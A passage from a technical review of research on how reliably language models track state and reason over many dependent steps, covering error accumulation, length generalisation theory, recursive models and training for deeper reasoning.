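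Self-conditioning cannot explain every collapse. If one unrepaired mistake counts as failure, a chain that is still succeeding contains no mistakes to copy, so whole-chain accuracy depends only on how often the model errs after a correct history. Qwen3-32B's drop below 50% within 15 turns must therefore have another cause, and so must the collapse on the hidden-formula test, where every term in the prompt is correct. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely and lowers scores on tasks that tolerate some errors.

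A chain fails at its first error, so further errors can't lower accuracy. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* overlooks this when it argues that accuracy must fall faster than p^N because one error makes the next more likely. Here p is the accuracy of each step and N is the number of steps. Guo and colleagues correctly point out that their own bound holds however strongly errors cluster.

### What thinking changes

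Thinking mode eliminated self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking the Gemma 3 models to write a chain of thought did not eliminate self-conditioning.

The team offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or leaving their earlier thinking out of the conversation history may help. The models did not refer to their previous answers when reasoning. They can safely ignore those answers when keeping a running total, because all the words are still in the conversation, but this would fail if an earlier answer were the only record of the state.

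Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The team looked for the largest number of words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. These are the results for four thinking models from 2025, with the constant step accuracy that each would imply:

| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
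|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These are not strictly depths, because a model can add numbers in any order or in separate groups. A second test therefore used products of small matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Without a chain of thought, no model could multiply even two matrices. Thinking helped substantially, as it had with addition.

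Other forms of extra computation helped less. Sampling many short answers and taking the most common one helped only slightly, even when the samples used as many tokens as a chain of thought. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first but used up its context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made new mistakes during the check.

Some kinds of earlier mistake still harm models that think before answering. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing their own. In the Game of 24, where the solver must combine four numbers to make 24, seeing one wrong solution reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 78% to 43%. Its new solutions also resembled the wrong one more closely than solutions written from scratch did. Telling models that the solution they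 had been given was wrong did not remove the effect.

Stronger models' scores fell less. GPT-5's score fell by about six percentage points on one set of competition problems and by less than one on another. A wrong draft also contains a full line of argument about the same problem, whereas a wrong running total is a single number that the model can ignore.

Removing old text from the context can help. Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate running total for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the most recent turns, because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. *LEAD* (2026) compares shortening the context with giving the model each step as a separate problem, and finds that separating the steps improves reliability more.

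### The case for a limit in attention

Guo and colleagues argue that the main problem is attention. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on their swap puzzles, which had 8, 12 or 16 items to put in order. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, unaided accuracy ranged from 17% to 42%.

They then checked whether models fail because they reason for too short a time. One prompt gave the number of swaps in the shortest solution, and another encouraged longer, more careful reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little:

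| Depth | Unaided | Told the right length | Urged to reason longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 51.4% | 43.7% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 26.2% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 8.0% | 6.8% |

On puzzles deeper than 20, giving the models the right length added an average of 5.7 percentage points across all twelve, and urging them to reason longer added about 1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B (training it further) on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length added 0.9 points. Access to an exact solver helped far more than any of these.

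Guo and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model of errors. Let ε(i) be the probability of an error at step i when all earlier steps are correct. They assume that it rises in a straight line:

ε(i) = ε0 + γi/L

Here ε0 is the baseline error rate and L is the number of steps over which attention can still pick out the state well enough. In this formula γ is the rate at which attention decays, not next-step accuracy. A chain of m steps is free of errors with probability

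(1 − ε(1)) × (1 − ε(2)) × … × (1 − ε(m))

Because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of all the error rates. The baseline contributes mε0 to that sum. The rising part contributes γ/L times 1 + 2 + … + m, which is m(m + 1)/2. Therefore

accuracy ≤ exp(−mε0 − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are ε0 = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001. At 30 steps, the baseline contributes 0.6 to the exponent and the rising part contributes 0.465, which limits accuracy to 34%. The baseline alone would limit it to 55%. GPT-4o's actual accuracy at 30 steps was 34%.

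### Does the evidence show a ceiling?

In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Guo and colleagues conclude that "decoder-only attention has a state-tracking ceiling". Most language models are decoder-only transformers. The evidence that this architecture imposes a ceiling is much weaker than the evidence that accuracy falls.

The match at 30 steps is not an independent test, because the team fitted ε0 and γ/L to the same accuracy curve. The proof does not involve attention and would hold for any error rate that rises linearly, whatever the cause. The curve depends on γ and L only through their ratio, so doubling both would leave it unchanged. The data therefore cannot show that attention retains the state for 150 steps, the value the team assumed for L.

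Guo and colleagues estimate that attention can carry about 18,425 bits in one layer of a model with GPT-4o's presumed dimensions. This is far more than the puzzles need, since the order of 16 items takes about 44 bits to specify. They suggest instead that the amount of information available at each step shrinks as the chain grows, but they say that rigorously proving this link is an open problem.

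The paper's most direct evidence comes from attention entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its attention. In five open models, entropy rose as the chain got longer, and accuracy was lower where entropy was higher. But entropy and accuracy both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The measured rise in attention entropy is also too small to explain the growth in errors. GPT-4o's fitted error rate grows by 5% of its starting value at each step. Attention entropy starts at about 4.2 bits and grows by 0.023 bits per step, or 0.55% of its starting value, so it accounts for about 11% of the required growth. Guo and colleagues attribute the rest to a decline in attention to the tokens that record the state, but they did not measure that decline separately.

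They also report that cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context from 128,000 to 8,000 tokens barely changed its horizon, and conclude that context window size is not the cause. But the model's answers averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so the limit would seldom have removed anything.

The claim that larger models have longer horizons is based on results from four open models. The two with 7 or 8 billion weights have horizons of 19 and 20 steps, and the two with 70 or 72 billion both have horizons of 28 steps. The team relates the difference to the width of the models' layers, but acknowledges that the total number of weights fits the results equally well.

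The horizons of the two larger models are also hard to reconcile with their accuracy. Under the team's error formula, a 50% horizon of 28 steps implies at least 37% accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20, if depths are spread evenly within each range. But Llama-3.3-70B scored 24.6% and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 27.8%. GPT-4o scored 28.3% with a horizon of 22, so the effect of model size may be smaller than it appears.

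Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.7% at depths up to 10, but only from 27.7% to 29.3% at depths 21 to 30. Guo and colleagues say that fine-tuning can lower the baseline error but not the rate at which errors increase. However, a lower baseline error would help at every step, so the benefit should build up over a long chain. The per-step improvement seen on shallow puzzles would have raised accuracy at depths 21 to 30 to about 38%. The model may instead have learned something specific to short puzzles. This result comes from one small model and 5,000 examples, and other training methods do extend reliable depth.

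Finally, a limit in attention should apply to other tasks too, but horizons vary greatly between tasks. DeepSeek-R1 has a horizon of 29 swaps in these puzzles, yet it could add more than 100 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test. The comparison is imperfect because the puzzles also require the model to choose its moves, and the sum can be split into parts.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a run of 196 dependent tool calls that carried out MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint. It presents the result as evidence that errors need not accumulate in a long transcript. To make the arithmetic reliable, the system repeated each elementary operation and compared the results.

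Guo and colleagues say their view would change if a model without tools reached 76 to 94% accuracy beyond the horizon. GPT-5 scored 80% on sums of 2,176 numbers, which is within that range, but that task has less real depth. In the swap puzzles, twelve models lost accuracy in a similar way, and simple changes to the prompt did not prevent it. These results do not show that attention was the cause or that transformers cannot do better.

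### Is the error rate constant or rising?

Even without a ceiling, the error rate could rise with depth. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues found that a rising error rate explains 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 71% for a constant rate. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* reports that a constant rate explains more than 90% of the variation on its grid and pointer tasks. It rejects a curve with accelerating errors, but without a formal comparison.

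A constant error rate fits some of the benchmark's results badly, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on the grid. At its estimated accuracy of 0.955 per step, DeepSeek's model should have solved 79% of pointer problems with 5 updates and 40% of those with 20, but it solved 38% and 53%. Neither a constant nor a rising error rate would make deeper problems easier, so something besides depth must have affected those scores.

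The swap puzzles have a different weakness. An order of 8 items is never more than 28 swaps from the target, so the deepest puzzles need 12 or 16 items, which makes each state longer and easier to get wrong. If errors are more common in larger puzzles, the error rate will appear to rise with depth even if it stays constant within each puzzle. Guo and colleagues found similar horizons in other tasks where the size of the state stays fixed, but a horizon alone cannot show whether the error rate rises.

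A direct test would give the model correct histories of many different depths, keep the number of items fixed, and measure next-step accuracy. If GPT-4o's fitted error rates are right, its error rate should rise from 2.1% at step 1 to 5% at step 30. About 640 trials at each of those steps would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter could then add mistakes to the histories to measure self-conditioning, and add irrelevant text to measure the effect of length.

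Sinha and colleagues' experiment with corrected histories comes closest to this. By turn 100, errors had increased in the smaller models but hardly at all in the largest. This suggests that a rising error rate is common but not universal, at least when each step is as simple as one addition.

Within a single task, some kinds of step can also become more error-prone late in the chain while others do not. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time with thinking turned off. For each record, it had to update a counter, add two numbers and recognise whether it had seen the record's code before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the counter wrong. Its error rate on the additions was roughly stable, although the data do not rule out a modest increase. Its error rate on recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step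 in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

That rise came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it about as often early in the run as late. An error rate can therefore rise because later steps involve harder questions, even if the same question has not become harder.

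Serval also found that a model that counts perfectly under some conditions can fail under others. When irrelevant text appeared before each new record, the counter failed in all 20 runs. In a separate test, Serval changed the counter in the model's earlier output by 10, and the model continued from the wrong number in every run. When each later message stated the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

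## Can a transformer learn a rule that holds at any length?

A transformer can express a rule if some setting of its weights would carry out the rule correctly, but it learns the rule only if training leads to such a setting. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that earlier proofs show a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, if it writes out its steps. In principle, then, a transformer with a long enough chain of thought does not have the limit that Guo and colleagues suspected in what attention can express.

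Those proofs construct the weights by hand, so they do not show that training on problems with up to 50 steps would produce weights that still work at 500. Many rules fit the short examples equally well, and only some of them hold at greater lengths.

### Tasks that are simple for a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a way to predict which rule a transformer will learn. They start from RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer computes. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as the input requires. Their restricted version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a text. A program can only compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one.

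Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer trained from scratch will probably generalise to inputs longer than those in its training data if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training examples must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Copying illustrates both outcomes. To copy "a c d b", a model that has just written "c" can find the earlier "c" and write whatever followed it. This works at any length if every symbol is different. In "a b a a b", one "a" comes before a "b" and another before an "a", so the model has to track its exact position in the string. Models trained to copy strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two symbols, models failed beyond their training length.

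Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, has no short RASP-L program either. Models that wrote no intermediate steps did no better than chance on strings five or more bits longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues then put a label before each bit and trained models to write the label of each 1 followed by the running parity. For the input a0 b0 c1 d1 e0, the model writes "+ c − d +", where + means even and − means odd. Every model trained this way on strings of up to 40 bits solved strings of 50.

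Written steps help only if each one is simple for a transformer. When the team added written steps to the task of finding the most common symbol in a string, accuracy fell, because producing those steps required a more complex program than the task itself.

Varying the length of the training sequences also mattered. Models that learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers could produce sequences of 100, but models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

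The conjecture cannot predict how far a model will extrapolate, and finding the shortest program that fits a set of examples is probably intractable. Zhou and colleagues also do not claim that trained models contain the programs they describe.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) stated the idea precisely enough to prove it. They extended a language called C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet some condition, add or subtract these counts, and compare them. The extended version also lets programs look back a fixed distance or use a repeating pattern of positions.

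C-RASP can decide whether a string of any length has more 1s than 0s by comparing two counts. It cannot find the latest value in a list of updates. Suppose a and b are two values and e means "no change". The latest value in "a e b e" is b, and the latest value in "b e a e" is a, although both strings contain each symbol the same number of times. Looking back a fixed distance does not help in general, because any number of e's can follow the last update.

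A second argument explains why copying is hard. To process the second half of a text, a transformer covered by the theorem needs at most C × log N bits of information about the first half, where N is the length of each half and C does not depend on N. If C were 50, this limit would be about 500 bits at N = 1,000 and 1,000 bits at N = 1,000,000. Copying a random string of 0s and 1s requires all N bits, so these transformers must fail once the string is long enough.

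The main theorem guarantees length generalisation for every task that has a C-RASP program, but only for an idealised learner. This learner is given the correct output for every input up to half its maximum length and fits them all perfectly. Among the transformers that do so, it selects one close to the simplest, by a measure that penalises attention between distant positions. If the maximum length is large enough, the learner is correct on every input up to that length. The theorem does not specify how large the maximum length must be, and it does not cover ordinary training, which uses a sample of examples and may produce a different solution.

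Huang and colleagues tested the predictions by training small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of 101 to 150. The tests included 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks that had long puzzled researchers because transformers could learn some but not others. The team found C-RASP programs for 13 of the tasks and proved that none exists for the other four, which include the latest-value task. The models generalised on the 13 tasks with programs and failed on the other four. The team chose training settings partly by accuracy on strings of up to 100 symbols, which gave the models a better chance of succeeding on every task and makes the failures more convincing.

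### Why writing out steps is not always enough

Theorists use a class of problems called TC⁰ to judge how well a problem suits parallel computation. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length. The circuits may get wider, within limits, as the input grows. Each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Parity is in this class, but theorists believe, though they have not proved, that tracking swaps among five objects is outside it, because they expect the number of layers needed to grow with the number of swaps. Many researchers have therefore attributed the success of chain of thought to its ability to solve problems outside TC⁰.

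Kraus and colleagues prove that this ability does not carry over to guaranteed length generalisation. If a C-RASP program can produce the whole chain of thought from a fixed set of symbols, the problem is in TC⁰, however long the chain is.

The proof again uses the limit on information. The information the chain uses from the input fits into a few counts and some detail about the last few symbols. Suppose the chain depends on three counts from a 100-bit input. Each count is between 0 and 100, so there are at most 101³ (about a million) possible summaries, compared with about 10³⁰ possible inputs. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table built in advance. The table would be impractical to build, but its existence is enough to put the problem in TC⁰.

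Chain of thought can help even with problems in TC⁰. For example, no C-RASP program can compute parity immediately, but one can do so by writing suitable intermediate steps.

For a problem outside TC⁰, the result shows only that the idealised learner will keep failing if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths. It doesn't rule out training on 50 steps and succeeding at 100, or even at every length that fits in a real model's context. The proof applies to transformers with learned position codes or none. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with rotary position codes, which many large models use.

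### Labels and recorded changes

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols in a row of cells. To imitate one in text, a model must repeatedly find the right cell and then its latest value. This requires copying from an arbitrary position and finding the last update, and C-RASP cannot do either in general.

Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem with signpost tokens, which label each cell uniquely so that a model can find it by matching the label instead of calculating its position. They solve the second by recording how a value changed as well as its new value.

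Here are two histories of a variable with the label x, each written in both formats:

| Update | History A, values | History A, changes | History B, values | History B, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 0 | x = 0 | x = 0 | x = 0 |
| 1 | x = 1 | x: 0→1 | x = 1 | x: 0→1 |
| 2 | x = 0 | x: 1→0 | x = 1 | x: no change |
| 3 | x = 1 | x: 0→1 | x = 0 | x: 1→0 |

In the value format, both histories contain two 0s and two 1s, but A ends at 1 and B ends at 0. Counting cannot tell them apart. In the change format, each possible value v gets a score:

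score(v) = (1 if x started at v, otherwise 0) + changes into v − changes out of v

In history A, the value 0 has a score of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the value 1 has a score of 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. In history B, the value 0 has a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the value 1 has a score of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The current value always has a score of 1, so the model can find it without knowing which update came last.

Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both devices, a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine in a way that the idealised learner will extend to longer problems. For a machine with one tape, the chain needs four tokens per machine step, plus the output.

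The guarantee requires an unlimited supply of labels. A real model has a limited context, so it needs only about half as many labels as the context has tokens, or 32,000 for a context of 64,000. Training must also cover labels that short problems would never reach, so Kraus and colleagues start the labels at a random point in each example.

The proof assumes that the model makes no mistakes, and a mistake may do more harm in the change format. If the entry "1→0" were missing from history A, the scores would be −1 and 2, and neither value would qualify. In the value format, the next correct update replaces a wrong one.

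### How well the formats work

Kraus and colleagues compared the formats by training transformers with 25 million weights on problems of up to length 30 and testing them up to length 60. For parity, the usual working gives the running parity after every bit, so 0010100 becomes "E E O O E E E", where E is even and O is odd. The change format records only the starting value and each flip, "E O E". The model then only has to stop when the number of letters is one more than the number of 1s, instead of finding the matching bit at each step. Models using this format remained accurate at twice the training length, while those using the usual working failed.

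Signposts clearly improved generalisation when models evaluated logical formulas. For swaps among five objects, models with signposts generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improved generalisation further.

An error analysis supports the explanation. In a version of the swap task with only two kinds of object, signposts greatly reduced copying mistakes, but models still updated the state wrongly in longer problems. Recording changes kept these update mistakes rare too.

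The results are better evidence that the formats can work than that they work reliably. The team ran seven random seeds across three training settings and reported the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy on longer problems. When they trained on up to 50 swaps instead of 30, only one run with both devices generalised. They suspect these models needed more training.

Kraus and colleagues also tried the formats on three existing models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Signposts generally improved accuracy on logical formulas and swap puzzles, especially longer ones. However, the labels in the formulas also showed which parts to combine and in what order, so part of the improvement may come from having that information in the prompt. In another test, models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. They did much better when comments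 in the program recorded each change, but the experimenters had already worked out those changes.

### When seeing everything makes the wrong rule easier

Labels help a model find the right information in a long text. Another approach is to show the model only the information it needs. Yang and colleagues compare ordinary chain of thought with a recursive model, which solves each part of a problem in a separate context and returns only the answer. An outside program keeps track of which context is open.

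In the paper's example, add(square(double(2)), 1), the model keeps only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. In an ordinary chain of thought, the 4 and the 6 are still visible when the model writes its final answer. In the recursive model, the context for "square" receives the 4 and returns 6, and the context for "add" receives only the 6.

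The extra information does little harm on familiar problems. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can imitate the recursive one with only a constant factor more weights, and they measure a rule's simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe it. If a learner picks the simplest rule that fits n random training examples, and the correct rule takes k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on similar examples is at most

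(k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With k = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.7%. If ordinary chain of thought needed twice as many bits to describe the same rule, the limit would still be only 1.4%.

On unfamiliar problems, the preference for simplicity can cause errors, because the simplest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues built a shortcut into their training data to test whether models would use it. They used expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is itself a calculation and only the last digit of each result is kept. If Z is 4, squaring it gives 6, and squaring again gives 6. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled Z. In this example Y is 8, because 6 + 8 = 14, which ends in 4. A model with access to the whole trace can therefore skip the squaring and addition and copy the 4. If a test problem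 has Y = 1 instead, the correct answer is 7, but copying still gives 4.

Both kinds of model scored 100% on problems like those in training. On the changed problems, the recursive model scored 87.3% and the ordinary one 7.0%. There, 92.7% of the ordinary model's answers matched the shortcut. Across six such tests, the recursive model scored at least 86% on the changed problems and the ordinary model at most 15%.

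A short proof connects shortcuts to simplicity. Suppose a rule that reads the whole trace fits the training data and is simpler than any fitting rule that reads only the current context. If its answers did not depend on the surrounding text, it would work equally well on the current context alone. The recursive model could then use it too, which contradicts the assumption that every fitting rule available to that model is more complex. The rule's answers must therefore depend on the surrounding text, and it will get at least one familiar subproblem wrong when that text is removed.

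The argument assumes that the learner finds the simplest rule under a fixed measure of simplicity, which ordinary training may not do. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to include each subproblem in the training data both on its own and inside longer traces. A shortcut can then no longer be simpler than every rule that uses only the current context, but it could be equally simple, so the learner might still choose it.

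### How far recursion extends the range

The ordinary model's collapse on longer traces, described earlier, looks very different beside the recursive model's results. Both trained on expressions whose full working took at most 595 tokens:

| Length of full working, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
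| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2–3 | 95.7–98.6% | 6.2–10.6% |
| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The recursive model can solve long problems because most of their parts look like parts it saw in training. Its accuracy dropped in the last row partly because some individual contexts were longer than any in training. It scored 85.0% when those problems were excluded, so long contexts did not cause all of its errors. Yang and colleagues also found that the recursive model stayed accurate when calls were nested more deeply than in training, while the ordinary model steadily got worse.

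The planted shortcuts show that models will use a misleading pattern, but they don't show that such patterns caused the collapse on longer traces. Untrained position codes could also have contributed. These models learn a separate code for every position, and the ordinary model would never have used the later codes in training unless the team shifted its examples along the context, as Zhou and colleagues did. The recursive model rarely uses the later codes because each new context starts from the first position.

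### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from small models, arguing that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from training data. Besides the failures on new combinations and string lengths described earlier, their models failed on problems with one or three operations when trained only on problems with two.

Their models could also reach the right answer through the wrong steps. After learning to apply two operations in one order, a model correctly answered every problem that used the reverse order, but its written steps were always wrong. It had applied the operations in the order it learned, which happens to give the same final result.

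This is good evidence that a model can write fluent steps without following the rule it was given. It is weaker evidence about chain of thought in general, because training on a single length or number of steps does little to make a model learn a rule that covers others. Zhou and colleagues saw the same failure in their counting task, but it disappeared when they varied the training lengths.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the error on new data is at most the sum of the training error, a term that grows with the difference between the new data and the training data, and a term for limited samples. This limit allows errors to grow as the data become less familiar but doesn't require them to. They say their conclusions extend to large pretrained models, but they did not test any. Their standard model has four layers and represents each token with 32 numbers.

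In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) come closer to realistic conditions by fine-tuning pretrained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models had to decide whether logical statements were true. Some learned to write a proof first, while others learned to answer immediately. All were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements with longer proofs.

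Writing proofs helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but hurt when the statements were similar and the proofs long. On problems about fitting pigeons into too few holes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered immediately beat its proof-writing counterpart by up to 50 percentage points. In general, the proof-writing models gave fewer wrong verdicts but often failed to reach one on long proofs.

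Pretraining therefore does not remove the problem, at least in models that learn to imitate proofs. Tong and colleagues caution that their setting does not fully model systems that learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

The theorems settle even less about such systems. They apply to a learner that sees every short example of one task, whereas a large model learns from a huge mixture of tasks and lengths and can generate its own labels. They also concern behaviour as length grows without limit, but every real model has a limited context.

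The StateBench results described earlier show that the theory fits current models only loosely. No C-RASP program can find a variable's latest value, yet recent models did this well in long inputs. They failed on swaps, as one would expect from the theory, but they also failed on additions. Adding up a list of numbers is a TC⁰ problem, so the barrier that Kraus and colleagues proved cannot explain that failure.

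## Can further training or a different architecture extend reliable depth?

Further training can teach a model to solve problems as deep as the new examples. Getting it to solve deeper problems is harder, and how much deeper it can go depends heavily on its architecture and training.

### What it costs to train for depth

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more training a deeper task needs. Their problem generator, ScaleLogic, builds each proof backwards from its conclusion. To prove "Alice is a mammal", it might add the rule "If Alice has fur, then Alice is a mammal", then a rule that would prove Alice has fur, and so on until the proof reaches the chosen depth. The statements left unproved become the given facts. The actual problems use made-up five-letter words, so general knowledge doesn't help, and each conclusion has only one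 proof.

Every problem has four candidate conclusions. The generator leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the others by removing or reversing a single statement. The model must pick the conclusion it can still prove, so guessing scores 25%.

The team trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with its thinking mode off, and rewarded only correct final answers. To train for depth D, they mixed problems of every depth from 1 to D. They then counted the training steps, T, that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems from the same mix. The results fit a power law:

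T = a × D^γ

This γ is a scaling exponent for the cost of training and has nothing to do with next-step accuracy. It grew as the team allowed more kinds of rule:

| Logic | Exponent γ | Increase in training steps when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

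In the simplest logic, the model reached 90% at depths up to 96 after 80 training steps. In the richest, it needed 98 steps for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14. The fitted curve predicts about 2,500 steps for depth 28, but the team trained no deeper than 14 in that logic, so this estimate is untested.

Counting training steps also understates the computation needed, because deeper problems have longer prompts and answers. When Wang and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead, the exponent for the richest logic rose to 3.12, which means that doubling the depth takes almost nine times as much computation. Starting with shallow problems and gradually adding deeper ones lowered the exponent in training steps from 2.60 to 2.30.

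Rewarding only the final answer could have taught the model a shortcut, so the team used a theorem prover to check its written reasoning. A model trained to depth 8 made about 50 statements per correct response, and 94.6% of them followed from the given facts. In 89.4% of correct responses, the chosen answer also followed from what the model had already written, so most of its success came from real deduction.

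### Past the trained depth

The same models did much worse on depths they had not seen. In the richest logic, the models trained to depths 12 and 14 fell to chance at about three times their training depth, and they had become unreliable well before that. At depth 28, accuracy was 40%, the score a solver would get by working out one answer in five and guessing the rest. Lack of space probably did not cause the decline, since the team let the models write four times as much as in training.

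Even so, 40% matched the best of six much larger models that had no training on these problems. GPT-4o was close to chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The other four, all reasoning models and including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, got clearly worse after depth 12, though one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, was still above chance at depth 32, the deepest level tested. Each score comes from only 30 problems, and stronger models have appeared since.

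How well training on easy problems carries over to harder ones also depends on the subject. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematical problems from the two easiest levels of each type. Accuracy on logic-grid puzzles started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 at harder ones. On geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels and 8 at harder ones.

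The weakest result was on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%. Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training made no difference at level 5. This may be weak evidence about depth, because the level of these problems depends on the size of the answer. The training was also brief, with about a hundredth as many problems as ScaleLogic typically supplied.

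Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, increased the amount of reasoning a model can use rather than the depth of the task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with up to 16,000 tokens per answer. Its accuracy on competition problems kept improving when they raised the limit to 32,000, whereas other open reasoning models gained almost nothing from the extra tokens.

Their explanation is that extra space lets a model retry, which helps only if the model can recognise its mistakes. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.8, the chance that every attempt fails is about 11% with ten attempts and about 1% with twenty.

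Setlur and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. After training with 500 to 1,000 tokens per answer, the model was still improving at 8 to 16 times that length. On long multiplication, which the model was bad at checking, 16 times the length added at most two percentage points. Extra length helped much more after the team taught the model to check its multiplication.

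However, the gain from using sixteen times as many tokens comes from a longer search. Each Countdown equation needs only a few operations, no matter how many equations the model tries. A longer search is useful when a checker is available, but it doesn't show that the model can carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

### Is the limit in the architecture?

Wang and colleagues concluded that failures on long chains "are not fundamental to the underlying architecture". Guo and colleagues concluded the opposite after fine-tuning on worked solutions barely improved accuracy on deep swap puzzles, though the two experiments differ in several ways.

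The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 examples, whereas training in the richest logic of ScaleLogic used about 200,000 of the model's own attempts for depth 8 and about 850,000 for depth 14. Model size does not explain the disagreement, because the model that barely improved had 8 billion weights and the one that improved greatly had 4 billion.

The training method also differed, since one model imitated solutions and the other learned from its own successes and failures. But imitation can also work. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 100,000 correct proofs for two passes, and it scored 97.3% on new problems up to depth 8, compared with 90.3% for reinforcement learning with the same number of training sequences. However, imitation lowered the model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests from 49.4% to 24.1%, while reinforcement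 learning raised it to 55.7%.

The small gain from 5,000 examples is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. ScaleLogic is also a counterexample to any general limit at 19 to 31 steps, the range Guo and colleagues estimated, because training on "if–then" rules reached depth 96. The 90% score averages all depths up to 96, but even if every error fell in the deepest third, accuracy there would be about 70%.

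That doesn't settle the question for harder tasks. To follow "if–then" rules, a model has to remember little more than the latest conclusion, but a swap puzzle can require it to remember the order of 16 items and also plan a route. In the richest logic, training stopped at depth 14, which is below the disputed range. The evidence supports the view that training can raise the limit, though the resources needed grow with depth. It doesn't show that any single trained model has no limit.

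### Reusing the same layers

A recurrent or looped transformer sends its internal state through some of its layers repeatedly, instead of using each layer once. It can therefore do more computation on a deeper problem without adding weights or generating text between passes.

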